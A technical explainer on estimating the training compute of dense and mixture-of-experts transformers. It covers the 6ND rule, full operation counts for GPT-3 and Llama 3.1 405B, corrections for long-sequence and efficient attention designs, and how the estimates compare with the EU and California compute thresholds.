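# Estimating the training compute of dense and mixture-of-experts transformers, and applying the estimate to compute thresholds

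## What a FLOP count of training measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. Researchers use the total to compare models of different designs and dates, because models trained with more compute tend to perform better. Legislators use it to decide which models a law covers. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26.

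Many developers publish a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, but not the total number of operations used in training. That total then has to be estimated from the published figures to judge whether the model is above or below a legal threshold.

Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold can depend on which parameters are counted. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), trained on 33 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, here 49 billion. A common approximation, the 6ND rule, allows six operations per parameter per token. Counting all the parameters gives 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, well above both thresholds, while counting only the 49 billion gives 9.7 × 10^24,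 about 3 per cent below the European threshold of 10^25. The smaller figure is the right starting point, but it is so close to the threshold that even a small amount of computation omitted by the rule could put the total above it.

### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point number is stored in a form like scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent that moves ("floats") the point. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this includes copying a number. In practice nobody counts copies. The European Commission's own worked examples use the 6ND rule, which covers only multiplications and additions.

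FLOP is a quantity of computation and FLOP/s is a speed. They are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the plural of the quantity. Policy proposals often use both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how states could halt AI development, gives 10^20 FLOPS as an example limit on a computing cluster and 10^25 FLOP as an example limit on a training run. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Older papers also use the petaFLOP-day, which is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is roughly 116,000 petaFLOP-days.

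FLOP counts can differ by a factor of two depending on how they treat the fused multiply-add, a single instruction that chips usually use to perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, warns that some profilers (programs that measure what software does) count this instruction as one operation. Chip makers count it as two in their published speeds, and Epoch AI does the same. If a profiler that counts it as one reports 6 × 10^24 for a training run, the run appears to fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but under Epoch AI's convention it took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold. Anyone who takes a figure from a paper has to find out which convention the paper uses.

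The numerical precision used in training does not affect the FLOP count. Developers increasingly train with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, since shorter numbers need less memory and chips can often process them faster. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its database, does not adjust for precision, and the European Commission (2025), in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, tells providers to count all operations equally. A FLOP total is therefore a poor measure of cost or time, because two runs with the same total can differ a good deal in chip-hours if one of them used shorter numbers or newer chips.

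### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and counting their operations requires only an outline of how they work. A transformer's first component, the embedding, is a table with one row for each of the V tokens in the model's vocabulary. Each row is a vector of h numbers, where h is the hidden size. The model looks up the row for each incoming token. A lookup involves no arithmetic, so the embedding adds parameters to the model but no operations to the count.

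The vectors then pass through L successive layers, each with two blocks. In the attention block, tokens exchange information. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant each token is to each other token, uses the scores to mix the values, and multiplies the mixture by a fourth matrix. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one or two matrices that widen it, often to 4h numbers, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix that returns the vector to length h. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for every item in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

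The N parameters are the entries of all these matrices. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, includes an exercise with h = 4,096, L = 64 and V = 32,000. With these values, the feed-forward blocks have 12.9 billion parameters, the attention blocks have 4.3 billion, and the embedding and unembedding together have only 0.26 billion, for a total of 17.4 billion (the textbook rounds its inputs and gets 16 billion). Almost all the parameters are in the layers, and about three quarters of those are in the feed-forward blocks, so developers of mixture-of-experts models split up the feed-forward blocks when they want a token to skip most of the parameters.

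### The cost of a matrix multiplication

Most of what a transformer does with its parameters is matrix multiplication, and a small case shows the price. Take a matrix with 2 rows and 3 columns and multiply it by one with 3 rows and 2 columns:

| | First matrix | Second matrix | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8 | 58, 64 |
| Row 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 9, 10 | 139, 154 |
| Row 3 | | 11, 12 | |

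The 58 comes from the first row of the first matrix and the first column of the second: 1 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 11. This takes three multiplications and two additions. Each of the product's four entries takes the same five operations, so the full product takes 20.

In general, an m-by-k matrix times a k-by-n matrix has mn entries, each of which needs k multiplications and k − 1 additions. The exact total is mn(2k − 1), which engineers round to 2mkn. The rounded formula is a poor approximation for the small example, giving 24 instead of 20, but with k = 4,096 it gives 8,192 operations per entry instead of 8,191. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide* gets 2mkn directly by counting k fused multiply-adds per entry, at two operations each.

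In a transformer, the first matrix usually holds one token vector per row and the second holds parameters. Then m is the number of tokens, kn is the number of parameters in the second matrix, and the formula gives two operations per parameter per token. The exception is the scoring and mixing step inside attention, which multiplies token vectors by other token vectors. These operations involve no parameters, so a count based on N leaves them out.

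Steps other than matrix multiplication add little to the FLOP count. In the textbook's model, a feed-forward matrix that widens a vector from 4,096 to 16,384 numbers takes about 8,200 operations for each number it produces, while the simple function that follows takes a handful. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) sorted the operations in BERT, an early transformer from Google, into matrix multiplications, normalisations (which rescale a set of numbers) and steps that treat each number separately, and found that the multiplications were the most compute-intensive. Large matrix multiplications also use a chip efficiently, because doubling the sides of two square matrices increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data the chip must fetch and store only fourfold. The chip therefore spends more of its time calculating and less of it waiting for memory. According to *How To Scale Your Model*,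 this largely explains why the field settled on architectures that consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

### Forward pass, backward pass and update

Training repeats a cycle that starts with the forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of B sequences, each s tokens long, and predicts the next token at every position. Software then compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and combines the errors into one number, the loss.

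The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers and computes a gradient for every parameter. The gradient measures how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradients for the matrix's parameters and one to compute the gradients for its inputs, which the preceding layer needs to compute its own gradients.

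Suppose the 2-by-3 matrix in the small example holds two tokens and the 3-by-2 matrix holds six parameters. The forward pass takes 24 operations by the rounded formula. Computing the gradients for the parameters multiplies a 3-by-2 matrix by a 2-by-2 one, which takes another 24. Computing the gradients for the inputs multiplies a 2-by-2 matrix by a 2-by-3 one, which takes 24 more. The total is 72, or six operations per parameter per token, which is where the 6 in the 6ND rule comes from.

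The last step is the update, in which an algorithm called the optimiser uses the gradients to adjust every parameter slightly. Estimators leave it out because it happens once per batch rather than once per token. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, used batches of 25,000 tokens. At six operations per token, the two passes performed about 150,000 operations on each parameter for every update, while a typical optimiser needs perhaps a few dozen. Current batches contain millions of tokens, so the optimiser's share is now even smaller.

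A finished model runs only forward passes when people use it. The operations in these passes don't count as training compute, even though they can add up to many times the training total over the life of a popular product.

### Two routes to an estimate

One way to estimate training compute is from the architecture and the data, by multiplying the number of operations per token by D, the number of tokens processed. Another is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because developers often do not report the share of peak speed and outsiders have to assume it.

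Developers use both methods. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model from Switzerland, uses a short script to add up all the major operations in the architecture, and reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for the version with 70 billion parameters. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the further training of existing models, starts from chip time. It converts its larger model's total of about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, to show that the model is far from the European threshold.

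### From 10^23 to 10^27

The table gives one model for each power of ten. Its smallest entry comes from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that lists 6ND estimates for a series of open models. The second column shows how long a cluster running at a constant 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined peak of about 44,000 B200 chips, would take to reach each power of ten. Real runs achieve perhaps 30 to 50 per cent of the peak, so they would take two to three times as long.

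| FLOP | Time at 10^20 FLOP/s | A model in this range | Its training compute | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 17 minutes | Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba) | 3.7 × 10^23 | *ÜberWeb*, parameters and tokens |
| 10^24 | 2.8 hours | Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | *Apertus*, full architecture |
| 10^25 | 28 hours | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, parameters and tokens |
| 10^26 | 12 days | Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, chips, time and company statements |
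| 10^27 | 116 days | none documented | | |

The bottom of the range, 10^23 FLOP, also has a legal meaning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above that level helps to identify a model as general-purpose if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. Epoch AI reports that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Master were the first to pass that mark, two years before language models did.

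Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. In 2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for its successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may exist, since most leading companies publish nothing about theirs. Not every leading model has used this much compute. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes the training that follows the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

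For a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the estimator first uses active parameters and tokens to get a count of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimator then corrects for what the simple rule omits, mainly the scoring and mixing in attention, and checks the result against chips and hours if the developer has published them. The next step is to decide what to include. After the main run, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them, and the count so far contains none of this. Comparing the count with 10^25 means little until these steps are done, because the gap is only 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than the compute used to train Qwen3-1.7B.

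## Counting the operations of a dense transformer

In a dense transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer, so the compute needed to train on one batch depends on only five numbers: the number of layers L, the hidden size h, the sequence length s, the vocabulary size V and the number of sequences in the batch B. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives a layer-by-layer count, which was used to report the speed of the training software. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) restates the count in the form used below. Both papers count only matrix multiplications.

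### The forward pass

In the standard layer, the attention block has four h by h matrices, and the feed-forward block has two matrices, one h by 4h and one 4h by h. A batch holds Bs tokens, and the 2mkn formula gives the number of operations in each step from the shapes of its matrices.

1. Queries, keys and values. The model multiplies the token vectors, a matrix with Bs rows and h columns, by three h-by-h matrices. Each product takes 2Bsh² operations, which makes 6Bsh² for the three.
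2. Attention scores. Within one sequence, the model multiplies the queries (s by h) by the keys (h by s), which takes 2s²h operations. The B sequences in the batch take 2Bs²h.
3. Weighted sum. The scores (s by s) multiply the values (s by h), for another 2Bs²h.
4. Output projection. The fourth attention matrix takes 2Bsh².
5. Feed-forward block. Widening the vectors takes 2 × Bs × h × 4h = 8Bsh² operations, and narrowing them takes the same, for a total of 16Bsh².

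In practice, models split the queries, keys and values into shorter pieces called heads and compute the scores separately for each head. This doesn't change the count, because with 96 heads, each head's vectors have h/96 numbers, and 96 small products take as many operations as one large one.

One layer therefore takes 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h operations. The s² term comes from the part of attention that depends on context length. If the sequences become twice as long, this part takes twice as many operations per token, while every other step takes the same number per token as before.

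After the last layer, the unembedding multiplies the token vectors by an h-by-V matrix once, which takes 2BshV operations.

### The backward pass

As in the earlier 2-by-3 example, each multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the gradients of the weights and one for the gradients of the inputs. If a step multiplies token vectors X (Bs by h) by a weight matrix W (h by h), and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the result, then the gradient for the weights is X transposed (rows and columns swapped) times G, and the gradient for the inputs is G times W transposed. Both products have the same three dimensions as the forward product (Bs, h and h), so each also takes 2Bsh² operations. The backward pass therefore takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

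Computing the attention scores also takes twice as many operations in the backward pass as in the forward pass, even though that step has no weights. Queries and keys both come from learned weight matrices, so the backward pass has to compute a gradient for each.

Epoch AI lists some exceptions for neural networks in general. The first layer of a network often works directly on the data and needs no gradient for its inputs, which lowers its ratio of backward to forward operations to one to one. With very small batches, the weight update is no longer negligible and the ratio rises to three to one. Neither case matters much for a large language model. The inputs to its first layer come from an embedding table that is also trained, so the layer has to compute their gradient. Training batches also contain millions of tokens, which makes the weight update negligible.

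The ratio applies to operations, not time. Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model at 7.7 milliseconds for the forward pass and 11.9 for the backward pass, a ratio of about 1.5. Part of the reason for the lower ratio is probably that their software sent data between chips while calculating gradients, which reduced the waiting time in the backward pass.

The table gives the cost of each step with the backward pass included, and the number of parameters each step uses.

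| Step | Forward | Forward and backward | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value and output projections, per layer | 8Bsh² | 24Bsh² | 4h² |
| Scores and weighted sum, per layer | 4Bs²h | 12Bs²h | none |
| Feed-forward block, per layer | 16Bsh² | 48Bsh² | 8h² |
| Unembedding, once | 2BshV | 6BshV | Vh |

Adding up L layers and the unembedding gives 72BLsh² + 12BLs²h + 6BshV. Taking out the largest term as a common factor gives the usual form:

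FLOP per batch = 72BLsh² (1 + s/6h + V/12Lh)

Narayanan and colleagues give a version of the formula that starts with 96 instead of 72, because their software ran the forward pass a second time to save memory.

### From the full count to 6ND

Each layer has 4h² parameters in its attention block and 8h² in its feed-forward block, so the L layers together have N ≈ 12Lh² parameters. The leading term of the formula, 72BLsh², equals 6 × 12Lh² × Bs, or six operations per parameter for each of the Bs tokens in the batch. Over all D tokens in the training run, this term adds up to 6ND.

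The other two terms in the bracket are what 6ND leaves out. The vocabulary term, V/12Lh, is the number of parameters in the unembedding divided by the number in the layers. If N includes the unembedding, 6ND already covers this term exactly. The sequence term, s/6h, is the context-dependent attention compute, which no choice of N can cover properly. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) identifies attention as the only non-negligible error in 6ND. Both terms are small for wide models with short sequences, but can be large for small models or long sequences.

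The formula N ≈ 12Lh² assumes a feed-forward width of 4h, but the count of six operations per parameter per token holds for a weight matrix of any shape. If the developer has published the number of parameters, an estimator can use it and ignore the widths. The six-operation rule requires that each token pass through each parameter exactly once, which is false for models that reuse the same layer several times. It also requires that training update all the parameters, since a frozen matrix needs no gradient for its weights.

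The formula also leaves out everything that is not a matrix multiplication. The largest such step inside attention is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) count three operations per score for this step in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. In OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), that comes to about 590,000 operations per token in each layer, against 3.7 billion for the matrix multiplications. Normalisation performs a few operations on each of a token's 12,288 numbers, which is similarly tiny. The formula also omits the optimiser's update, which happens only once per batch.

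### The origin of the rule

The rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied how a language model's loss falls as its size, data and compute grow. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. To estimate the compute of each run, they counted two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, and wrote the total as 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of updates.

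In 6ND, D must be the number of tokens processed during training, which is the product BS. Kaplan and colleagues used D for the size of the dataset, which can be quite different. OpenAI assembled about 499 billion tokens of text for GPT-3 but trained it on 300 billion. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages. Using the dataset's size for D would overstate GPT-3's training compute by two thirds.

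Kaplan and colleagues deliberately left out part of attention, which they counted as 2Lsh operations per token in the forward pass, because h was much larger than s/12 in most of their models. With their usual sequence length of 1,024 tokens, s/12 is about 85. Their figure is half of the 4Lsh in the Nvidia formula, as *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* also points out. The smaller figure is the count for one of the two multiplications if every token attends to every other, or for both if each token attends only to earlier ones.

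The rule has since become standard. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, included it in a 2023 post on transformer arithmetic because few people in the field knew the equations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses it for Alibaba's dense Qwen3 models.

Researchers who use the rule don't always define N the same way. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The two groups also disagreed about how fast the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found roughly C^0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.5. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the treatment of embeddings is one of the main reasons for the difference, because it biases the estimates for small models. *Logarithmic-time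 Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same training runs with three formulas for compute, and the exponent relating loss to compute ranged from 0.065 to 0.074.

The N used to count operations should include the layers and the unembedding but not the input embedding, which is only a lookup. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a study of small models loosely inspired by biological neurons, distinguishes this parameter count from the other two and identifies it as the one to use in 6ND. The total parameter count is correct for models that use a single matrix as both embedding and unembedding. For models with two separate matrices, the total is too high by Vh, which is less than 1 per cent in the largest dense models.

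### GPT-3

GPT-3 is now mainly of historical interest, but it follows the standard layer closely and OpenAI published all the formula's inputs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gives L = 96, h = 12,288, a feed-forward width of 4h, s = 2,048 and 300 billion training tokens. The vocabulary has 50,257 items. OpenAI packed short documents together to give every training sequence the full 2,048 tokens, so there is no need to guess an average length.

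In the forward pass through one layer, each token takes:

- 906 million operations for the queries, keys and values (6h²)
- 50 million for the scores and 50 million for the weighted sum (2sh each)
- 302 million for the output projection (2h²)
- 2,416 million for the feed-forward block (16h²)

This adds up to 3.72 billion operations per layer, or 357.6 billion for 96 layers. The unembedding adds 1.2 billion, for a total of 358.8 billion. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass gives 1.076 × 10^12 operations per token, and multiplying by 300 billion tokens gives 3.23 × 10^23 FLOP.

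The batch formula gives the same result. Narayanan and colleagues report that GPT-3 used a batch size of 1,536 sequences, or about 3.1 million tokens. Each batch takes 3.39 × 10^18 FLOP, and 300 billion tokens make up about 95,400 batches. OpenAI started with much smaller batches and increased their size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens. This changes the number of updates but not the total FLOP, which depends only on the number of tokens.

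The sequence term is 2,048 / (6 × 12,288), or 2.8 per cent, and the vocabulary term is 50,257 / (12 × 96 × 12,288), or 0.4 per cent. With N rounded to 175 billion, 6ND gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.5 per cent below the full count.

Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which they calculated with the same rule but a more precise parameter count of 174.6 billion. The formula also accounts for that count, since 12Lh² is 173.9 billion and one vocabulary matrix adds 0.6 billion. They left out what they called the attention operation because it typically takes less than 10 per cent of the compute in the models they compared.

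Even the 2.8 per cent is somewhat too high for GPT-3, because the formula assumes that every token attends to every other token in its sequence, while half of GPT-3's layers used a sparse pattern in which tokens attend to only some of the others. The saving is small at GPT-3's size. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), from the BLOOM team, calls it negligible for models above 100 billion parameters, because the large feed-forward blocks use most of the compute.

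### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about twice as large as GPT-3 and used about 120 times as much training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives L = 126, h = 16,384, V = 128,000, 15.6 trillion training tokens, and sequences of 8,192 tokens in the main run.

The model's layers differ from the standard layer in two ways. The model has 128 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, which the query heads share, so the key matrix and the value matrix each have h²/16 parameters instead of h². The attention block therefore has 2.125h² parameters instead of 4h². The feed-forward block has three matrices instead of two and widens the vectors to 53,248 numbers, or 3.25h, so it has 3 × 3.25h² = 9.75h² parameters instead of 8h².

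Each layer thus has 11.875h² parameters, and the 126 layers have 401.6 billion. Two vocabulary matrices of 2.1 billion each bring the total to 405.8 billion. The standard formula, 12Lh², gives 405.9 billion for the layers alone. This is close to the model's full size only by coincidence, because the formula overcounts the layers' parameters by almost exactly the number in the vocabulary matrices, which it leaves out.

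For Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta states 3.8 × 10^25, which matches 6ND with nothing added for the context-dependent cost of attention. Sharing keys and values doesn't reduce that cost, because each of the 128 query heads still computes its own scores. The sequence term is 8,192 / (6 × 16,384), or 8.3 per cent. This is three times as large as in GPT-3, because the sequences are four times as long and the vectors are only a third wider.

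The table sets out the full count for both models, using the actual shape of Llama's layers.

| | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layers | 173.9 billion | 401.6 billion |
| Parameters in the unembedding | 0.6 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 15.6 trillion |
| FLOP for the weight matrices in the layers | 3.13 × 10^23 | 3.76 × 10^25 |
| FLOP for the unembedding | 0.01 × 10^23 | 0.02 × 10^25 |
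| FLOP for scores and weighted sums | 0.09 × 10^23 | 0.32 × 10^25 |
| Full count | 3.23 × 10^23 | 4.10 × 10^25 |
| Developer's figure | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The full count for Llama is about 8 per cent above Meta's figure. It is an upper estimate because a model that predicts the next token needs attention scores only between each token and earlier ones, about half the number in the formula. Meta also blocked attention between different documents packed into the same sequence. The later stage that extended the context window to 128,000 tokens would need a separate count, with a much larger sequence term.

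Meta's own number is approximate. Meta used small training runs to predict the best model for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training that model requires 3.99 × 10^25 FLOP, 5 per cent more than the budget. Either way, Llama's training compute is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### A published comparison with 6ND

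Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, compared a fuller count with 6ND for six of their models. Besides the matrix multiplications in the layers, their list of operations includes the softmax and the unembedding. It also includes the input embedding, which they treat as a multiplication by a V-by-h matrix, although Epoch AI assigns it no operations. Their published ratios are:

| Parameters | Layers | Hidden size | Full count divided by 6ND |
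|---|---|---|---|
| 73 million | 10 | 640 | 1.03 |
| 305 million | 20 | 1,024 | 1.10 |
| 552 million | 24 | 1,280 | 1.08 |
| 1.1 billion | 26 | 1,792 | 1.04 |
| 1.6 billion | 28 | 2,048 | 1.03 |
| 6.8 billion | 40 | 3,584 | 0.99 |

They concluded that the differences were very small and did not affect their analysis. The ratio for the smallest model is surprisingly low, though, given that the sequence term alone is 53 per cent with a hidden size of 640 and sequences of 2,048 tokens.

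This seems to happen because two errors cancel. If we assume 2,048-token sequences and a vocabulary of 32,000, counting only the operations in the layers reproduces all six ratios to two decimal places. That count leaves out the embedding and unembedding, even though the appendix lists both, but the N in 6ND includes the vocabulary parameters. For the smallest model, 6ND therefore gains about as much from these parameters as it loses by leaving out context-dependent attention. Adding the unembedding to the count raises the ratio to about 1.30 for the smallest model and 1.01 for the largest. The comparison is good evidence for 6ND at 6.8 billion parameters but much weaker evidence below one billion.

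The same appendix revises the total for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, from 5.76 × 10^23 to 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the change to a slightly more accurate calculation. The 6ND rule gives 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP, so the new total is 25 per cent higher. The six ratios would suggest a much smaller gap, and the Gopher totals probably include some computation that the rule is not meant to cover.

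## Where the 6ND rule is wrong

For GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND rule comes within about 8 per cent of the full count. Both models have very wide layers, and their developers trained them mostly on fairly short sequences. The rule is less accurate when sequences are long compared with the hidden size, when a small model has a large vocabulary, and when the model uses a non-standard form of attention. For Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, a small dense model from 2025, the estimate ranges from 0.95 × 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP depending on what the estimator counts.

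### Long sequences

6ND mainly omits the attention compute that depends on context length. In training, this compute is 12aL operations per token, multiplied by the average number of tokens that each token attends to. Here L is the number of layers and a is the attention width, which is the number of query heads multiplied by the size of each head and can differ from the hidden size.

Published counts use different values for that average. The full-matrix convention counts every token as attending to all s tokens, which gives the standard formula's 12Lsh when a equals h. The causal convention counts only attention to the current and earlier tokens, because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. The first token attends only to itself, the second to two tokens, and the last to all s. A four-token sequence needs 10 of the 16 entries in its score matrix, and a 4,096-token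 sequence needs 50.01 per cent of its matrix. The causal convention therefore takes the average as s/2, which gives a count of 6Lsa per token.

Sources differ on whether to count the full attention matrix or only the half needed for causal attention. Hoffmann and colleagues and DeepSeek both reported that attention takes twice as much compute as Kaplan and colleagues had stated. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Tomer Porian and colleagues, suggests that Hoffmann's group and DeepSeek probably overlooked causal attention. The textbook *How To Scale Your Model* uses the full matrix. NVIDIA's documentation for a set of FLOP calculators, *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, uses half the matrix for models with the same type of attention as DeepSeek-V3, although NVIDIA's papers from 2021 and 2022 used the full matrix.

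The table applies both conventions to Llama 3.1 405B, as if Meta had trained the whole model at each length. N here is the 403.7 billion parameters in the layers and the unembedding.

| Sequence length | Added to 6ND, full matrix | Added to 6ND, causal | Attention's share of the total, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 32,768 | 34% | 17% | 14% |
| 131,072 | 134% | 67% | 40% |

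Meta used sequences of 8,192 tokens for the main run. At that length the causal correction is 4.2 per cent, which lowers the full count from 4.10 × 10^25 to 3.94 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4 per cent above Meta's own figure.

Developers usually train on very long sequences only for a short stage at the end, so the correction has to be weighted by the share of tokens at each sequence length. If 5 per cent of a model's tokens came in sequences of 131,072 and the rest in sequences of 8,192, the causal correction for a model of Llama's shape would be about 7 per cent. Applying the advertised context length of 131,072 to the whole run would add 67 per cent.

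The sequence length at which attention takes as much compute as the rest of the layer also depends on the convention. In the standard layer, it is s = 6h with the full matrix and s = 12h with causal attention. How To Scale Your Model puts it at 8h, because it uses the full matrix but assumes a feed-forward block with three large matrices instead of two. For a hidden size of about 8,000, 8h is roughly 64,000 tokens.

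The causal count is the better default because it includes only the operations the model needs. The full-matrix count is right if the training software computed every score and then discarded the ones for later tokens. Flash Attention, a widely used method that processes the scores in blocks, can skip blocks that contain only later tokens. It mainly reduces memory use, though, and the number of operations still grows with the square of the sequence length.

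Packing can reduce attention compute further. If a developer fills an 8,192-token sequence with four 2,048-token documents and blocks attention between them, the model needs only a quarter as many attention scores as for one long document. The value of s should then be the document length, provided that the software skips the blocked scores.

### Attention that covers fewer tokens

Many models from 2025 and 2026 use attention designed to be more efficient on long texts. Anyone correcting the count has to know whether a design shrinks the weight matrices, which N already reflects, or reduces the number of tokens each token attends to.

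Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values as in Llama 3.1, shrinks the key and value matrices but does not change the context-dependent cost. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 64 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, so its key and value matrices have a sixteenth of the parameters they would have without sharing. A published N already includes this saving.

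With sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the most recent w tokens. NVIDIA's calculator for gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, uses a window of 128 tokens in every second layer. In a layer with a window, the context-dependent compute per token is 12wa, and longer sequences do not raise it. For 4,096-token sequences, this is about 6 per cent of the compute for full causal attention. Since the other layers keep full attention, the context-dependent compute for the whole model falls by about half, and by no more than half at longer lengths. StepFun's Step3.5-Flash also has different numbers of heads in the two types of layer, so the estimator has to count each type separately.

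Sparse attention selects k earlier tokens for each token, wherever they are in the text. An extra component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens using little compute, and the main attention processes only the selected ones. For models of this type, such as GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, NVIDIA replaces s²/2 with s × k in the compute formula for the main attention. With k = 2,048, the main attention for a sequence of 131,072 tokens would need about 3 per cent of the usual causal compute. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, this formula gives no saving, but an exact count gives a saving of a quarter because the early tokens have fewer than 2,048 tokens before them.

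The indexer's compute still grows with the square of the sequence length, and NVIDIA counts its full score matrix. If the indexer's heads had a combined width one quarter that of the main attention, its scores alone would take a quarter as many FLOPs as ordinary causal attention, however small k is. Sparse attention can therefore greatly reduce the correction without making it negligible. The estimate also depends on when the developer switched sparse attention on, since a model released with it may have used full attention for most of its training.

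Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a table of fixed size, which the model updates at each token. For a head of size 128, a simple version takes about 4 × 128² operations per token in the forward pass, half to update the table and half to read it. An ordinary attention head takes the same number of operations when it attends to 128 tokens. The versions in use need more steps, but the number of operations per token still does not depend on s.

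Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models (2026) use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, in three quarters of their layers and full attention in the rest. Their s² term is therefore a quarter of what it would be with full attention in every layer. If Llama 3.1 405B had the same mix, its causal correction at 131,072 tokens would be about 17 per cent instead of 67, plus a small fixed amount of compute for the linear attention layers.

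| Type of attention | Tokens attended to, on average | At s = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-matrix convention | s | 131,072 |
| Causal, with or without shared keys and values | s/2 | 65,536 |
| Sliding window, w = 128 | about w | 128 |
| Sparse, k = 2,048, without the indexer | about k | 2,048 |
| Linear, simple version with heads of size 128 | fixed cost | equivalent to 128 |

The factor of six can also be wrong. Mamba layers, another alternative to attention, pass information along the sequence with a scan, which is not an ordinary matrix multiplication. NVIDIA counts six operations per parameter per token for the matrices on either side of the scan, but 21 operations per element for the scan itself, with seven in the forward pass and 14 in the backward pass.

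### Large vocabularies

The embedding and the unembedding each have Vh parameters, but only the unembedding adds noticeably to the count, at 6hV operations per token in training. (How To Scale Your Model derives this figure correctly but prints twice as much in its closing summary.)

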